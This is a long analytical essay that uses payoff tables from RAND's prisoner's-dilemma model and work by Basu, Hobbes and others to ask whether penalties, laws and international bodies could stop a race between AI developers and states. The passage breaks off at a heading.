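# Can regulators and international bodies change a race between AI developers?

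## The race, the possible enforcers and two kinds of conflict

In a race between AI developers, companies and the states that host them each try to build more capable artificial intelligence before the others do. While a developer spends time on testing, security or research into controlling its systems, a rival can pull ahead. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese developers include Alibaba and DeepSeek. Several of the people running these companies warn that hurried development could end in catastrophe, but their companies keep developing AI. Regulators or international bodies might be able to change that, or developers might fear falling behind more than any penalty they could face.

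The racers want several things at once. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. They write that whoever builds it first could gain new markets, a military edge, leverage over other states and influence over technical standards. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, adds nearer goals: skilled staff, the best current model, the top score on a test, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a contest for market share and investors' money. A company that needs revenue next year has a reason to hurry even if AGI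 is decades away.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. With gaps that small, he calls a six-week delay "very substantial". Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei also argues that capabilities must advance more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

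Governments compete alongside the companies. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, though it licenses some sales, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. In China, Alibaba has a roadmap towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), with more than $53 billion in investment, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026).

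### Who could act from outside

An external enforcer is a body outside the race that can penalise or reward the racers. A national regulator is the most readily available, since it can bind every company on its territory. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposes one modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft, and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. His later principles for legislation also include a regulator that could ban a release, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Siegler describes two other designs under discussion in August 2026: a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body to test models across the industry.

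A national regulator's direct authority mostly stops at the border. A US regulator can slow OpenAI and Anthropic together, but it can do little about what Alibaba trains in China. And if the race that matters is between the US and Chinese governments, the regulator works for one of the competitors.

The European Union is less directly involved in the race. It hosts few of the leading developers, but it can set conditions for selling in its market, and in 2024 it adopted the AI Act, a general law on AI. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) discusses states in a similar position, which deploy AI more than they build it. These states struggle to regulate developers because they compete with developers for talent, staff move back and forth between government and industry, and developers know more about their own systems. The post still concludes that regulation is worth attempting.

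An international agency could in principle cover both companies and states. Chatham House, the London policy institute, thinks foresight is unlikely to produce one, because the US hosts so many of the largest companies and has little incentive to constrain them. It thinks a durable system may come only after a crisis. Membership alone would not be enough. The forum post *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* argues that developers should gain more from following the rules than from secretly breaking them, and that requires some way of catching violators.

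That leaves a coalition of states, which would have to include the US and China or be strong enough to put pressure on whichever stayed out. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. VOA reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

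### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

What any of these bodies could achieve depends on why the developers are racing. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two main answers. Both use payoffs, which are numbers for how good an outcome is for a party. They cover everything the party cares about, including profit, national standing and fear of disaster. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is developer 1's payoff and the second is developer 2's.

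| | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer 1 races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose developer 2 holds back. Developer 1 then gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If developer 2 races, developer 1 gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Developer 1 does better by racing in both cases, and so does developer 2, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. Joint racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A promise to hold back doesn't help, since each party gains by breaking it.

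Now lower one payoff, the reward for racing against a rival who holds back, from 5 to 2.

| | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Developer 1 races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer now does better to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, but still does better to race if it expects its rival to race. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and this variety of it a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Two developers can be stuck in joint racing (the bottom right corner) even though neither wants to exploit the other. A coordination-driven conflict is one that persists in this way, because each party expects the others not to hold back, although all would prefer joint restraint.

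Such a conflict looks easy to settle from the outside. The forum post *An easy coordination problem* names Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei as people who warn of the danger while racing, and its author wonders what prevents them from agreeing to pause together.

A less hopeful possibility is "deadlock", in which the parties prefer joint racing to joint restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game of this form. In a single round, two players who both choose the unsafe option get 2 each, and two who both choose the safe one get 1 each. Only the risk of disaster turns this into a dilemma. Over a whole game, two always-safe players can expect 59 each, while two always-unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Joint racing becomes the worse outcome once the risk passes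 about 13 per cent. Below that level, an enforcer would be imposing restraint that neither player wants.

Researchers disagree about which game fits AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race between states as a prisoner's dilemma in which each state's payoff is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. That formula has no term for a catastrophe that harms both states, so it leaves out the fear that might turn the dilemma into a coordination game.

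### RAND's model of one decision

Abraham and colleagues put that fear into the payoffs, and either game can then come out. Their players are two countries. Each decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back (their "baseline" strategy) or to race (their "accelerated" one, which gives less priority to reducing risk). Exactly one of them will reach AGI first. Four quantities fix the payoffs:

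- **A** is the payoff for arriving first.
- **B** is the payoff for arriving second, from using AGI that the other country developed.
- **x** is the chance that a country which holds back arrives first although the other races. It lies between 0 and 0.5; if both move at the same pace, each has a chance of 0.5.
- **c** is the shared risk cost, the expected harm from rushed development. Both countries bear all of it as soon as either one races.

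Weighting A and B by the chances of arriving first and second, and subtracting c wherever anyone races, gives the full table, in which B + x(A − B) is a shorter way to write xA + (1 − x)B:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | (A + B)/2, (A + B)/2 | B + x(A − B) − c, A − x(A − B) − c |
| **Country 1 races** | A − x(A − B) − c, B + x(A − B) − c | (A + B)/2 − c, (A + B)/2 − c |

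If country 2 holds back, racing raises country 1's chance of arriving first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but also incurs the shared cost c. Racing is therefore better if (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c. If country 2 races, country 1 suffers c whatever it does, so racing is better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive whenever arriving first is better than arriving second.

So racing is always the best response to racing. It is also the best response to restraint if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the best response to restraint is restraint, and the game is a coordination game.

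Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, which makes (0.5 − x)(A − B) equal to 2. With c = 1 the payoffs are:

| c = 1 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Racing beats holding back by 7 to 6 against a cautious rival and by 5 to 3 against a racing one. Both countries race, and each loses a point compared with joint restraint. With c = 4:

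| c = 4 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Country 1 races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If its rival is cautious, a country now gets 6 from restraint and 4 from racing. If its rival races, it still does better by racing, which gets it 2 rather than 0, and raising c to 20 or 200 would not change that difference. Yet when both race, each gets only a third of the 6 it could have had.

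A larger c does lower the trust that restraint requires. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. By racing, the country gains 2 whatever the rival does, and loses c only if the rival would otherwise have held back. Restraint is therefore the better bet when q is greater than 2/c. At c = 4, the country must think its rival more likely than not to hold back, while at c = 20 a chance of just over one in ten is enough. At c = 1, racing is the better bet even if the country is certain that its rival would hold back.

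### Where the model is too simple

RAND's symmetrical table treats the two countries as equals, which real racers are not. In a preprint, Roussel and colleagues model a frontrunner and a laggard who each choose to race or pause, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In one case, which a symmetrical table cannot represent, the frontrunner prefers to pause while the laggard races. They also find that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when the two sides are nearly level. Their players are states, but if the same holds for companies, the leading US developers would be strongly tempted to cut corners, because only a few months separate them.

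Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same beliefs. Suppose instead that one thinks c is 1 and the other thinks it is 4. The first races whatever the other does. If the second knows this, it races too, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. With even one unworried country, the two no longer face a coordination game. A commenter on *An easy coordination problem* imagines a worse difference in beliefs, in which the risk gives a developer a reason to win because it considers a rival's superintelligence almost certain to be uncontrollable and its own less so.

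The single decision is also a simplification, and the RAND paper relaxes it in a longer version where the countries earn returns in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose the chance that AGI does not arrive is 0.8 in each round, and both countries fix their pace at the start. Under the paper's condition, joint restraint at c = 4 then remains an equilibrium only if a country that races alone earns less than 0.5 per round more than it would by holding back. Above that threshold, the extra revenue brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Revenue can also favor restraint. At c = 1, joint restraint becomes an equilibrium if holding back earns more than 0.25 extra per round.

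Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limits the assumption that a single racer brings on the whole of c and a second racer adds nothing. If the second racer added another 3 to the shared loss, joint racing in the last table would yield −1 each, while holding back against a racing rival would still yield 0. Restraint would then be the best choice whatever the other did. The claim that fear cannot stop a race therefore depends on each party believing that the danger exists whether or not it races.

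One argument against outside enforcement is that developers already expect a catastrophe if they all race, and that this catastrophe would be worse than anything an outside body could threaten. Their fear of it has not stopped them, because each expects the others to race whatever it does itself. On this argument, a smaller threat from outside will not stop them either. Whether that follows depends on how a penalty that falls only on those who race changes the payoff table.

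## What a penalty adds when the parties already fear catastrophe

Set out in steps, the argument against outside enforcement runs like this:

1. A threat can change what a party does only through what that party fears.
2. The racers already fear something terrible, whether a catastrophe that strikes everyone, defeat by a rival or their own ruin.
3. That fear has not stopped them from racing.
4. An outside enforcer can only threaten them with something less bad.
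5. So the enforcer's threat will not stop them either.

Don Ross describes similar reasoning about ethnic war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, where he summarises Russell Hardin's (1995) analysis of the Yugoslav civil war and the Rwandan genocide. On Hardin's account, most people on each side at first preferred general cooperation to the exclusive interests of their own ethnic group. But individual Serbs or Hutus did best by doing what other Serbs or Hutus did, for instance when they competed for jobs, and self-serving politicians encouraged them to rally around ethnicity. The clearest way to show that you belonged was to exclude the other group, which then rallied in self-defence, until each side believed it had to strike first. If Hardin is right, Ross writes, bringing in an enforcer such as NATO would not have been enough to change the game, because each side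 already expected the other to do something at least as bad as anything NATO could threaten.

Ross doesn't claim that Hardin is right. He also names a remedy, a "recalibration of evaluations of interests". This arguably happened in Yugoslavia when the Croatian army began to win decisively and the Bosnian Serbs decided that NATO peacekeepers would serve them better. His remark concerns two groups who feared each other, whereas many AI developers also fear an accident that would harm all of them, whoever caused it. A penalty interacts differently with that fear.

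### Hobbes's puzzle

Ross sets his remark against the theory of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who justified the state by its power to punish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes* describes his view that without a government, everyone lives in insecurity and has reason to fear violent death. People can end up fighting without being wicked, because if I think you might attack me, I am safer attacking you first, and you can work that out too. Hobbes writes in *Leviathan* (1651) that war follows where no visible power ties people "by fear of punishment to keep their covenants". His solution is a government that punishes promise-breakers so severely that people do better by keeping their promises.

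Even if the punishment is death, these people already fear a violent death. If that fear could not keep the peace, it is unclear why the fear of execution would.

People can avoid execution by their own conduct. Pomona College's *Hobbes on punishment*, a set of course notes, explains that a sovereign may punish only the guilty, so subjects stay safe by keeping the law. Enemies, however, may be attacked pre-emptively whatever they have done. Keeping promises therefore protects someone from execution under a government, but in a state of war it leaves him in as much danger as before, and perhaps more.

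The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Hobbes's government to an army that shoots deserters. A soldier waiting for an attack may reason that if his side is going to win, his own contribution probably won't matter, and if it is going to lose, staying will get him killed for nothing. Either way he is safer running. The more he fears defeat, the more reason he has to run, and if everyone reasons like this, the army collapses before the enemy arrives. Being shot for desertion is no worse than what soldiers already fear from the enemy, but the threat can still keep them at their posts because each soldier can avoid that punishment by staying.

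Punishment also reduces the original fear. Once people know that their neighbours face the same penalty, they have less reason to expect an attack and less reason to attack first. The argument against enforcement leaves out this effect by treating the parties' existing fear as fixed.

So steps 1 to 4 can all be true even if the conclusion is false. Fear of an outcome affects a choice only to the extent that the choice changes the chance of that outcome. A commuter may dread climate change far more than a parking fine, but the fine has more influence on where she parks.

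### Adding a penalty to the payoff table

RAND's model can quantify this. As before, let A = 10 for arriving first, B = 2 for arriving second, and x = 0.25 for the chance that a cautious country beats a racing one. The shared risk cost is c.

Now suppose that a country faces an expected penalty f only if it races, equal to the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that an enforcer detects and punishes the violation. A penalty of 10 with a one-in-four chance of punishment gives f = 2.5.

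| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 4 − c, 8 − c − f |
| **Country 1 races** | 8 − c − f, 4 − c | 6 − c − f, 6 − c − f |

When c = 1, the game without a penalty is a prisoner's dilemma. With a penalty of f for racing, a country facing a cautious rival gets 7 − f if it races and 6 if it holds back. Once f is above 1, neither country gains by racing while the other holds back, so joint restraint becomes an equilibrium. A country facing a racing rival gets 5 − f if it races and 3 if it holds back. Once f is above 2, holding back is better in this case too, so joint racing is no longer an equilibrium.

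With f = 1.5, then, the countries are in a coordination game and could still get stuck in a race. With f = 2.5, each country does best by holding back, whatever the other does. Both therefore hold back and get 6, and neither incurs the penalty.

The lower threshold is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, and the upper is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Both are calculated from RAND's table, but they are not RAND's results, because Abraham and colleagues include no penalty in their model.

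The shared risk cost, c, appears only in the lower threshold. Suppose c is 20. Two racing countries then get −14 each, and one that slowed down alone would get −16. It would be 2 worse off than if it had raced, and that gap stays the same however large c becomes. An expected penalty of 2.5 for racing, an eighth of c, lowers the payoff from racing to −16.5 and makes slowing down the better choice.

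Even a penalty too small to rule out joint racing makes restraint easier. Without a penalty, restraint is the better bet when the chance that the rival is cautious exceeds 2/c. An expected penalty of f lowers that threshold to (2 − f)/c. At c = 4, an expected penalty of 1 lowers it from one half to one quarter, and at c = 20 the same penalty lowers it from one in ten to one in twenty. Shared fear of catastrophe therefore makes an enforcer's job easier, because countries that fear it need less assurance of a rival's caution before they hold back.

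The fear also matters when the enforcer can reach only one side, as when a national regulator faces a rival abroad. Suppose that only country 2 faces the expected penalty of 2.5. It then holds back whatever country 1 does. If c is 4, as in the coordination game, country 1 gets 6 by holding back and 4 by racing, so it holds back too. A penalty on one country can therefore end the race for both, provided that country 1 knows about the penalty and fears the shared harm as much as the payoffs in the table imply. If c is 1, as in the prisoner's dilemma, country 1 races and gets 7, while country 2 gets 3. One-sided regulation then gives the lead to the unregulated country, and both countries still bear the risk.

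### If catastrophe would also destroy the prize

RAND's model subtracts a fixed sum, c, and leaves the value of winning unchanged. In the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), catastrophe replaces the prize. If neither side builds a superintelligence, both get 0. If only one side builds, it wins unless it loses control of its AI. If both build, each has an equal chance of finishing first. Losing is as bad as winning is good, and loss of control is a disaster for both.

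In this model the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is low and a stag hunt when it is higher. The threshold depends on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. Above the threshold, according to the post, a treaty doesn't strictly need enforcement. The hard part is assuring each side that the other is complying.

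The post has no penalty either, but one is easy to add. Let winning be worth 10 and losing −10, and let p be the chance of disaster. If its rival is racing, a side gains 10(1 − p) by racing too, so an expected penalty must exceed that amount to end joint racing. The amount is 9 when p is 10 per cent and 5 when p is 50 per cent. It falls as p rises because a victory that probably ends in disaster is worth less. It does not depend on how bad the disaster would be, just as RAND's upper threshold did not depend on c.

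When p is 1, disaster is certain and no penalty is necessary. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, takes roughly this position. It argues that any state that seriously understood the danger would have no incentive to rush ahead, and would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it out of fear for its own survival. That follows if the state believes nobody can win. A state that puts the chance of disaster at 50 per cent may be just as frightened for its people's lives, but it still has something to gain by racing against a rival that won't stop. So shared fear never makes a party slow down alone in RAND's table, or in the forum post's model when the chance of disaster is anything less than certain.

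### Fear of a rival

Racing alongside a rival does nothing to avoid the harm discussed so far, but it can make a country's own defeat less likely. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two writers who worry about such a defeat. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being left behind permanently, which would make any arms-control agreement unstable. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that a side that stopped building would have no way to retaliate if the other secretly continued and succeeded. This kind of fear is old enough to appear in *Leviathan*, where Hobbes (in the Early Modern Texts edition) describes kingdoms that expand their territory for their own security, claiming to be in danger of invasion.

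In RAND's table, fear of defeat would lower B, the payoff for coming second. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive. If B were −10 because coming second meant domination by an enemy, the difference between winning and losing would grow from 8 to 20, and the expected penalty needed to end joint racing would rise from 2 to 5.

| Payoff for arriving second | Shared risk cost | Joint restraint is an equilibrium if f is above | Joint racing ends if f is above |
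|---|---|---|---|
| B = 2 | c = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B = 2 | c = 4 | no penalty necessary | 2 |
| B = −10 | c = 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B = −10 | c = 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B = −10 | c = 20 | no penalty necessary | 5 |

In the fourth row, fear of defeat turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 4 and B = 2, two countries that trusted each other could hold back without an enforcer. When B falls to −10, a country facing a cautious rival gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so trust is no longer enough.

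The forum post reaches the opposite result, that fear of losing never turns its stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The results differ because restraint means a full stop in the post's model and a slowdown in RAND's. If both sides pause in the post's model, nobody builds a superintelligence, so neither has to fear losing while the pause lasts. In RAND's model, both countries continue at a slower pace and one still arrives second, so each side fears defeat even if the other keeps its word.

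The argument against enforcement is right that a larger fear of a rival requires a larger penalty, but the penalty still doesn't have to be as bad as defeat. With B = −10, losing is 20 points worse than winning, yet an expected penalty just above 5 is enough. This is because, when the rival races, racing too raises a country's chance of winning only from 25 to 50 per cent, which is worth a quarter of the 20 points. If a cautious country had no chance at all against a racing one (x = 0), the necessary penalty would be 10. It would approach the full 20 only if racing turned certain defeat into certain victory.

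That may be close to how people saw their position in the wars Hardin studied. If a group believes that it will be massacred unless it strikes first, and that striking first will save it, an enforcer has to threaten something as bad as massacre. Ross's remark is plausible for such a case. It would carry over to AI if developers or governments thought that holding back meant certain subjugation and that racing reliably prevented it, though two racers of similar strength can't both be right that racing reliably protects them.

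Fear of a rival can lead to violence as well as racing. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that other states may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States if they see American AI development as a severe enough threat. They suggest that the US could reduce this danger by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. In the payoff table, a rival that believed this would raise its estimate of B. If that estimate rose from −10 back to 2, the penalty needed to end joint racing would fall from 5 to 2 without any action by the enforcer. Ross similarly calls for a recalibration of interests.

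### When no penalty is large enough

A party can't lose more than it has. Suppose the most an enforcer can make a country or company lose is 8. To produce an expected penalty above 2, the enforcer must detect and punish racing more than a quarter of the time. To exceed 5, the threshold when the parties dread defeat, it must do so more than five-eighths of the time. If the prize for arriving first is 100 and B is 2, the expected penalty has to exceed 24.5, so an enforcer limited to 8 can't deter racing even if it catches every violation. An AI company that expects to win most of the world economy could be in this position, since any fine it could pay today would be small compared with that prize.

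A threat that grows with the prize would avoid this limit. For example, an enforcer could threaten to take away the advantage of a country that raced and arrived first, leaving it with only the payoff for second place. In RAND's table with x = 0.25, holding back is then always the better choice if the chance of losing the advantage is above one half, whether the prize is 10 or 100. But the enforcer would have to take the prize from the winner, which might be impossible if the winner has a superintelligence.

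This also matters for ordinary fines if the enforcer collects them after the race. Suppose the enforcer always detects racing, but a winner is too powerful to punish. When both sides race, each has an even chance of winning and escaping the fine, so the fine must exceed 4 for the expected penalty to exceed 2. The same is true if the enforcer can punish the winner but the loser is bankrupt and can't pay. If both problems occur, the enforcer can't collect from anyone, so the size of the fine makes no difference. To deter a developer that expects either to win everything or to be ruined, an enforcer would have to act during the race.

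Some parties are hard to deter because their identity is at stake. Ross notes that once people have made a political allegiance part of their identity, it is extremely difficult to offer them a competing incentive, because keeping their social identity is one of the things most people want most. A government that saw leadership in AI as part of the nation's identity could put a very high value on A, and on avoiding B, whatever the commercial stakes.

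### Mistrust and real conflicts of interest

How long an enforcer has to stay depends on whether the racers only mistrust each other or actually want different things. In the coordination game with B = 2 and c = 4, an expected penalty of 2.5 can bring both countries to hold back. If the enforcer then leaves, their restraint can continue as a self-enforcing agreement, because each country still gets 6 by holding back and only 4 by racing alone. At c = 1, a country that races alone without a penalty gets 7 rather than 6, so the enforcer has to stay permanently.

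Torges draws a related distinction in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, which is about how developers could stop their AI systems from fighting one another. He writes that agreements in coordination games are generally self-enforcing, unlike those in a prisoner's dilemma. But he separates pure coordination, where the parties only need to settle on the same thing, from cases where they disagree about which agreement to have. In his example, two people would both rather attend any concert together than go alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky.

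AI developers could have the same kind of dispute about how to slow down. A leader might want everyone to freeze at their present level, while a laggard might want time to catch up first. Suppose a freeze is worth 7 to the leader and 5 to the laggard, letting the laggard catch up first is worth 5 to the leader and 7 to the laggard, and continued racing is worth 2 to each. A penalty of 1 for racing lowers that 2 to 1. Both sides then have more reason to agree on something, but each still gains 2 more from its preferred terms than from the other's. Torges points out that if they meet repeatedly, each may refuse an agreement for a while in the hope of getting its preferred one later.

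He thinks that developers who can't tell who would gain most from a particular agreement have less reason to fight over its terms, but can still see the value of avoiding a conflict. If he is right, they should find it easier to agree on a slowdown while none of them can tell who would win the race.

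## Why an enforcer's threat is believed, or is not

In RAND's payoff table, an expected penalty of 2.5 was enough to stop both countries from racing. But to impose a penalty, inspectors must look for violations, officials must bring a case, a judge must rule against a powerful company, and someone must collect the fine or switch off the computers. All these people have their own interests, and if developers expect them not to act, even an enormous fine won't deter anyone.

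### What a law changes

In *The Republic of Beliefs*, Basu finds it puzzling that laws work at all. A law is only ink on paper, yet drivers slow down after a new speed limit is introduced, and traffic wardens chase the few who don't. Economists usually just subtract the expected fine from the lawbreaker's payoff, which treats enforcement as automatic.

The economists Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, turn the puzzle into an argument. They imagine a "Game of Life" that includes everyone: possible lawbreakers, but also police, judges, jailers and voters. A law leaves this game as it was, for the following reasons:

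1. Passing a law doesn't change what anyone is able to do. A judge can order someone to jail without a law, and a jailer can refuse to lock him up even if there is one.
2. It doesn't change what happens when people act in a certain way. If enough strong people try to put a man in a cell, he ends up in the cell.
3. If people care only about such physical outcomes, it doesn't change how much they like each outcome.
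4. The Nash equilibria depend on these things and on what people know. So unless the law gives people new information, the game has the same equilibria as before.

Suppose a law requires everyone to pay 12.27 per cent of their income in tax, with horrific consequences for anyone who doesn't, and everyone pays. They could all have paid the same amount without the law, provided that officials behaved as if it existed. Tax collectors would take a non-payer to court, a judge would sentence him, and a jailer would lock him up. Judges and jailers who refused would lose their jobs or go to jail themselves. Nobody would gain by being the only one to behave differently, so this is an equilibrium with or without the law. But without the law, nobody would have thought of 12.27 per cent. The law leads people to expect this equilibrium rather than one of the many others.

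The reverse also happens. Connecticut had a law against contraceptives for many years, but shops sold them openly and officials did nothing about it.

David Hume made a similar observation about rulers in the eighteenth century. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he writes that the governed always have more force than their governors, so governors have only opinion to support them. He thought this was true even of military dictatorships. *David Hume*, a synopsis of his essays, lists fear only among the secondary principles that strengthen or limit an authority already founded on opinion. A dictator can frighten his subjects only while his soldiers obey him, and each soldier's obedience depends partly on what he expects the other soldiers to do.

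### The enforcer's own payoff

Basu's 2018 lecture of the same name adds an enforcer to the prisoner's dilemma as a third player. The other two players are abstract, but they could be AI developers who choose between holding back and racing. The enforcer either does nothing or fines any developer that races. Each cell lists the payoffs to developer 1, developer 2 and the enforcer, in that order.

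| | Enforcer stands aside | Enforcer fines racers |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| **Only developer 1 races** | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
| **Only developer 2 races** | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| **Both race** | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

If the enforcer stands aside, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. The fine takes 2 from a developer that races, which makes holding back the better choice. In one of the two equilibria, both developers race and the enforcer stands aside, because standing aside gives it 2 rather than 0. In the other, both developers hold back and the enforcer is ready to fine them, because being ready to fine gives it 1 rather than 0. A law against racing changes none of the payoffs in the table, but it can lead all three players to expect restraint and enforcement.

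In this game, the two developers and the enforcer all choose at the same time. A real regulator usually learns what a company has done before deciding whether to punish it. Suppose developer 1 has raced and developer 2 has not. The enforcer gets 1 from imposing the fine and 2 from standing aside, so it stands aside. Developer 1 can predict this and races, since it will get 8 rather than 7. Developer 2 reasons in the same way, so the threat of a fine no longer deters either of them.

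To make the threat believable again, someone has to give the enforcer a reason to act after a violation. The enforcer must receive an extra payoff of more than 1 for fining a lone racer and more than 2 for fining two racers. This extra payoff could come from promotion, public approval or fear of being sacked.

Odorović, a law lecturer who reviewed Basu's book, asks what reason an enforcer would have to act without a law. A police officer might fine speeding drivers because his superiors would punish him otherwise, but she asks why they would punish him for ignoring something that no law forbids. She concludes that the law must change payoffs after all. Mailath and colleagues could answer that the superiors were always able to punish him, and that the law only leads everyone to expect that they will.

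This dispute is partly about how to represent the expected penalty. A table that contains only the developers includes the penalty in their payoffs. If the table also contains the officials, the penalty is a forecast of what they will do. Including the officials is useful in practice because it shows that a legislature that doubles a fine may achieve nothing if the officials who have to impose it still prefer not to.

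### What an enforcer can't create

The claim that law works through expectations also implies a limit. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, Myerson imagines strangers with name tags sitting in a circle. Each secretly writes down one player's name. If all the names match, the person named gets $200 and everyone else gets $100. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Before they write, someone walks in, puts a crown on one player's head and leaves. The crown changes no payoffs, but the players may well all write its wearer's name because each expects the others to. An outcome that people settle on for this reason is called a focal point.

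Myerson then changes the payments so that each player gets $100 every time anyone writes that player's name. Everyone now writes their own name, and a crown of any size wouldn't change that, because the game has only one equilibrium.

RAND's game with a shared risk cost of 4 is like Myerson's first version, because joint restraint is already an equilibrium. A respected body with no power to punish could therefore in principle end the race by naming a date for a pause, if each side expected the other to observe it. At a shared risk cost of 1, the announcement would be as useless as the crown in Myerson's second version, and restraint would require officials who would really punish racing. A law can coordinate those officials and the developers, but if none exist, it can't create an equilibrium that people's abilities and interests don't support.

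Mailath and colleagues set aside two ways around this limit. One is information, which they illustrate with a speed limit. Reckless drivers always speed, while prudent drivers obey the speed limit if they expect more than half of all drivers to do so. Reckless drivers make up either one third or two thirds of the population, and two thirds is three times as likely. A prudent driver therefore expects at most 7 in 15 drivers to obey, which is just under half, so everyone speeds. The outcome changes if a court knows the true proportion and announces a speed limit only when most drivers are prudent. Prudent drivers then infer from the announcement that they are in the majority, and two thirds of drivers obey.

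A regulator with access to several AI companies' safety tests and plans could play a similar role. If most of them would slow down but each doubts the others, they could learn from an order to slow down that most are willing. The regulator would also be tempted to issue the order when it knew most companies would ignore it, to get at least some restraint. The court in the example faces the same temptation. If it gives in and most drivers disobey, nobody ever follows its orders again. It therefore resists if it values the next period at least two thirds as much as the present one. Mailath and colleagues think the US Supreme Court faced this kind of choice over the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, when the government might have ignored a ruling against it and the Court might have lost its authority as a result.

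The other exception is that a law may change what people want. If someone feels guilty about breaking it, breaking it becomes less attractive even if no one is watching. In RAND's table, guilt worth more than 2 would end joint racing without inspectors, just as a fine of that size would if it were certain to be imposed. Odorović notes that Basu allows for such "pangs of conscience" late in his book, although Basu argued earlier that law leaves the game unchanged. Guilt might matter most among a company's engineers. Even if few executives felt guilty about breaking a ban, it could still slow the company down if enough engineers refused to do illegal work.

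### Punishment without a government

The people who punish don't have to be officials. Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, model a seller who can cheat two buyers. The seller loses enough to stop cheating only if both buyers refuse to trade for a period. But the buyers have different private ideas of what counts as cheating, and neither wants to give up a period's trade alone. They need a common source for deciding which acts are violations.

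Its rulings must be public, clear and stable, so that each buyer can predict what the other will do. They must also match each buyer's own views often enough to make the occasional boycott worthwhile. For this reason, Hadfield and Weingast say their model isn't a pure coordination game, in which any announcement would work. They find legal order without a central enforcer in medieval Iceland, among medieval merchants, and in California during the gold rush. They also doubt that a government can maintain legal order by force alone, without ordinary people willing to shun lawbreakers.

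Chip makers and cloud companies could play the role of the buyers in an AI race. If only one of them stops serving a developer that breaks a safety rule, the developer can go to a competitor, but if they all stop, it may have nowhere to train its next model. They would all have to recognise the same violation, so a rule such as "develop AI responsibly" would be too vague. Each supplier would also lose a large customer, so it would have little reason to join the boycott unless it expected the rule to protect it from something worse.

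### A regulator under pressure

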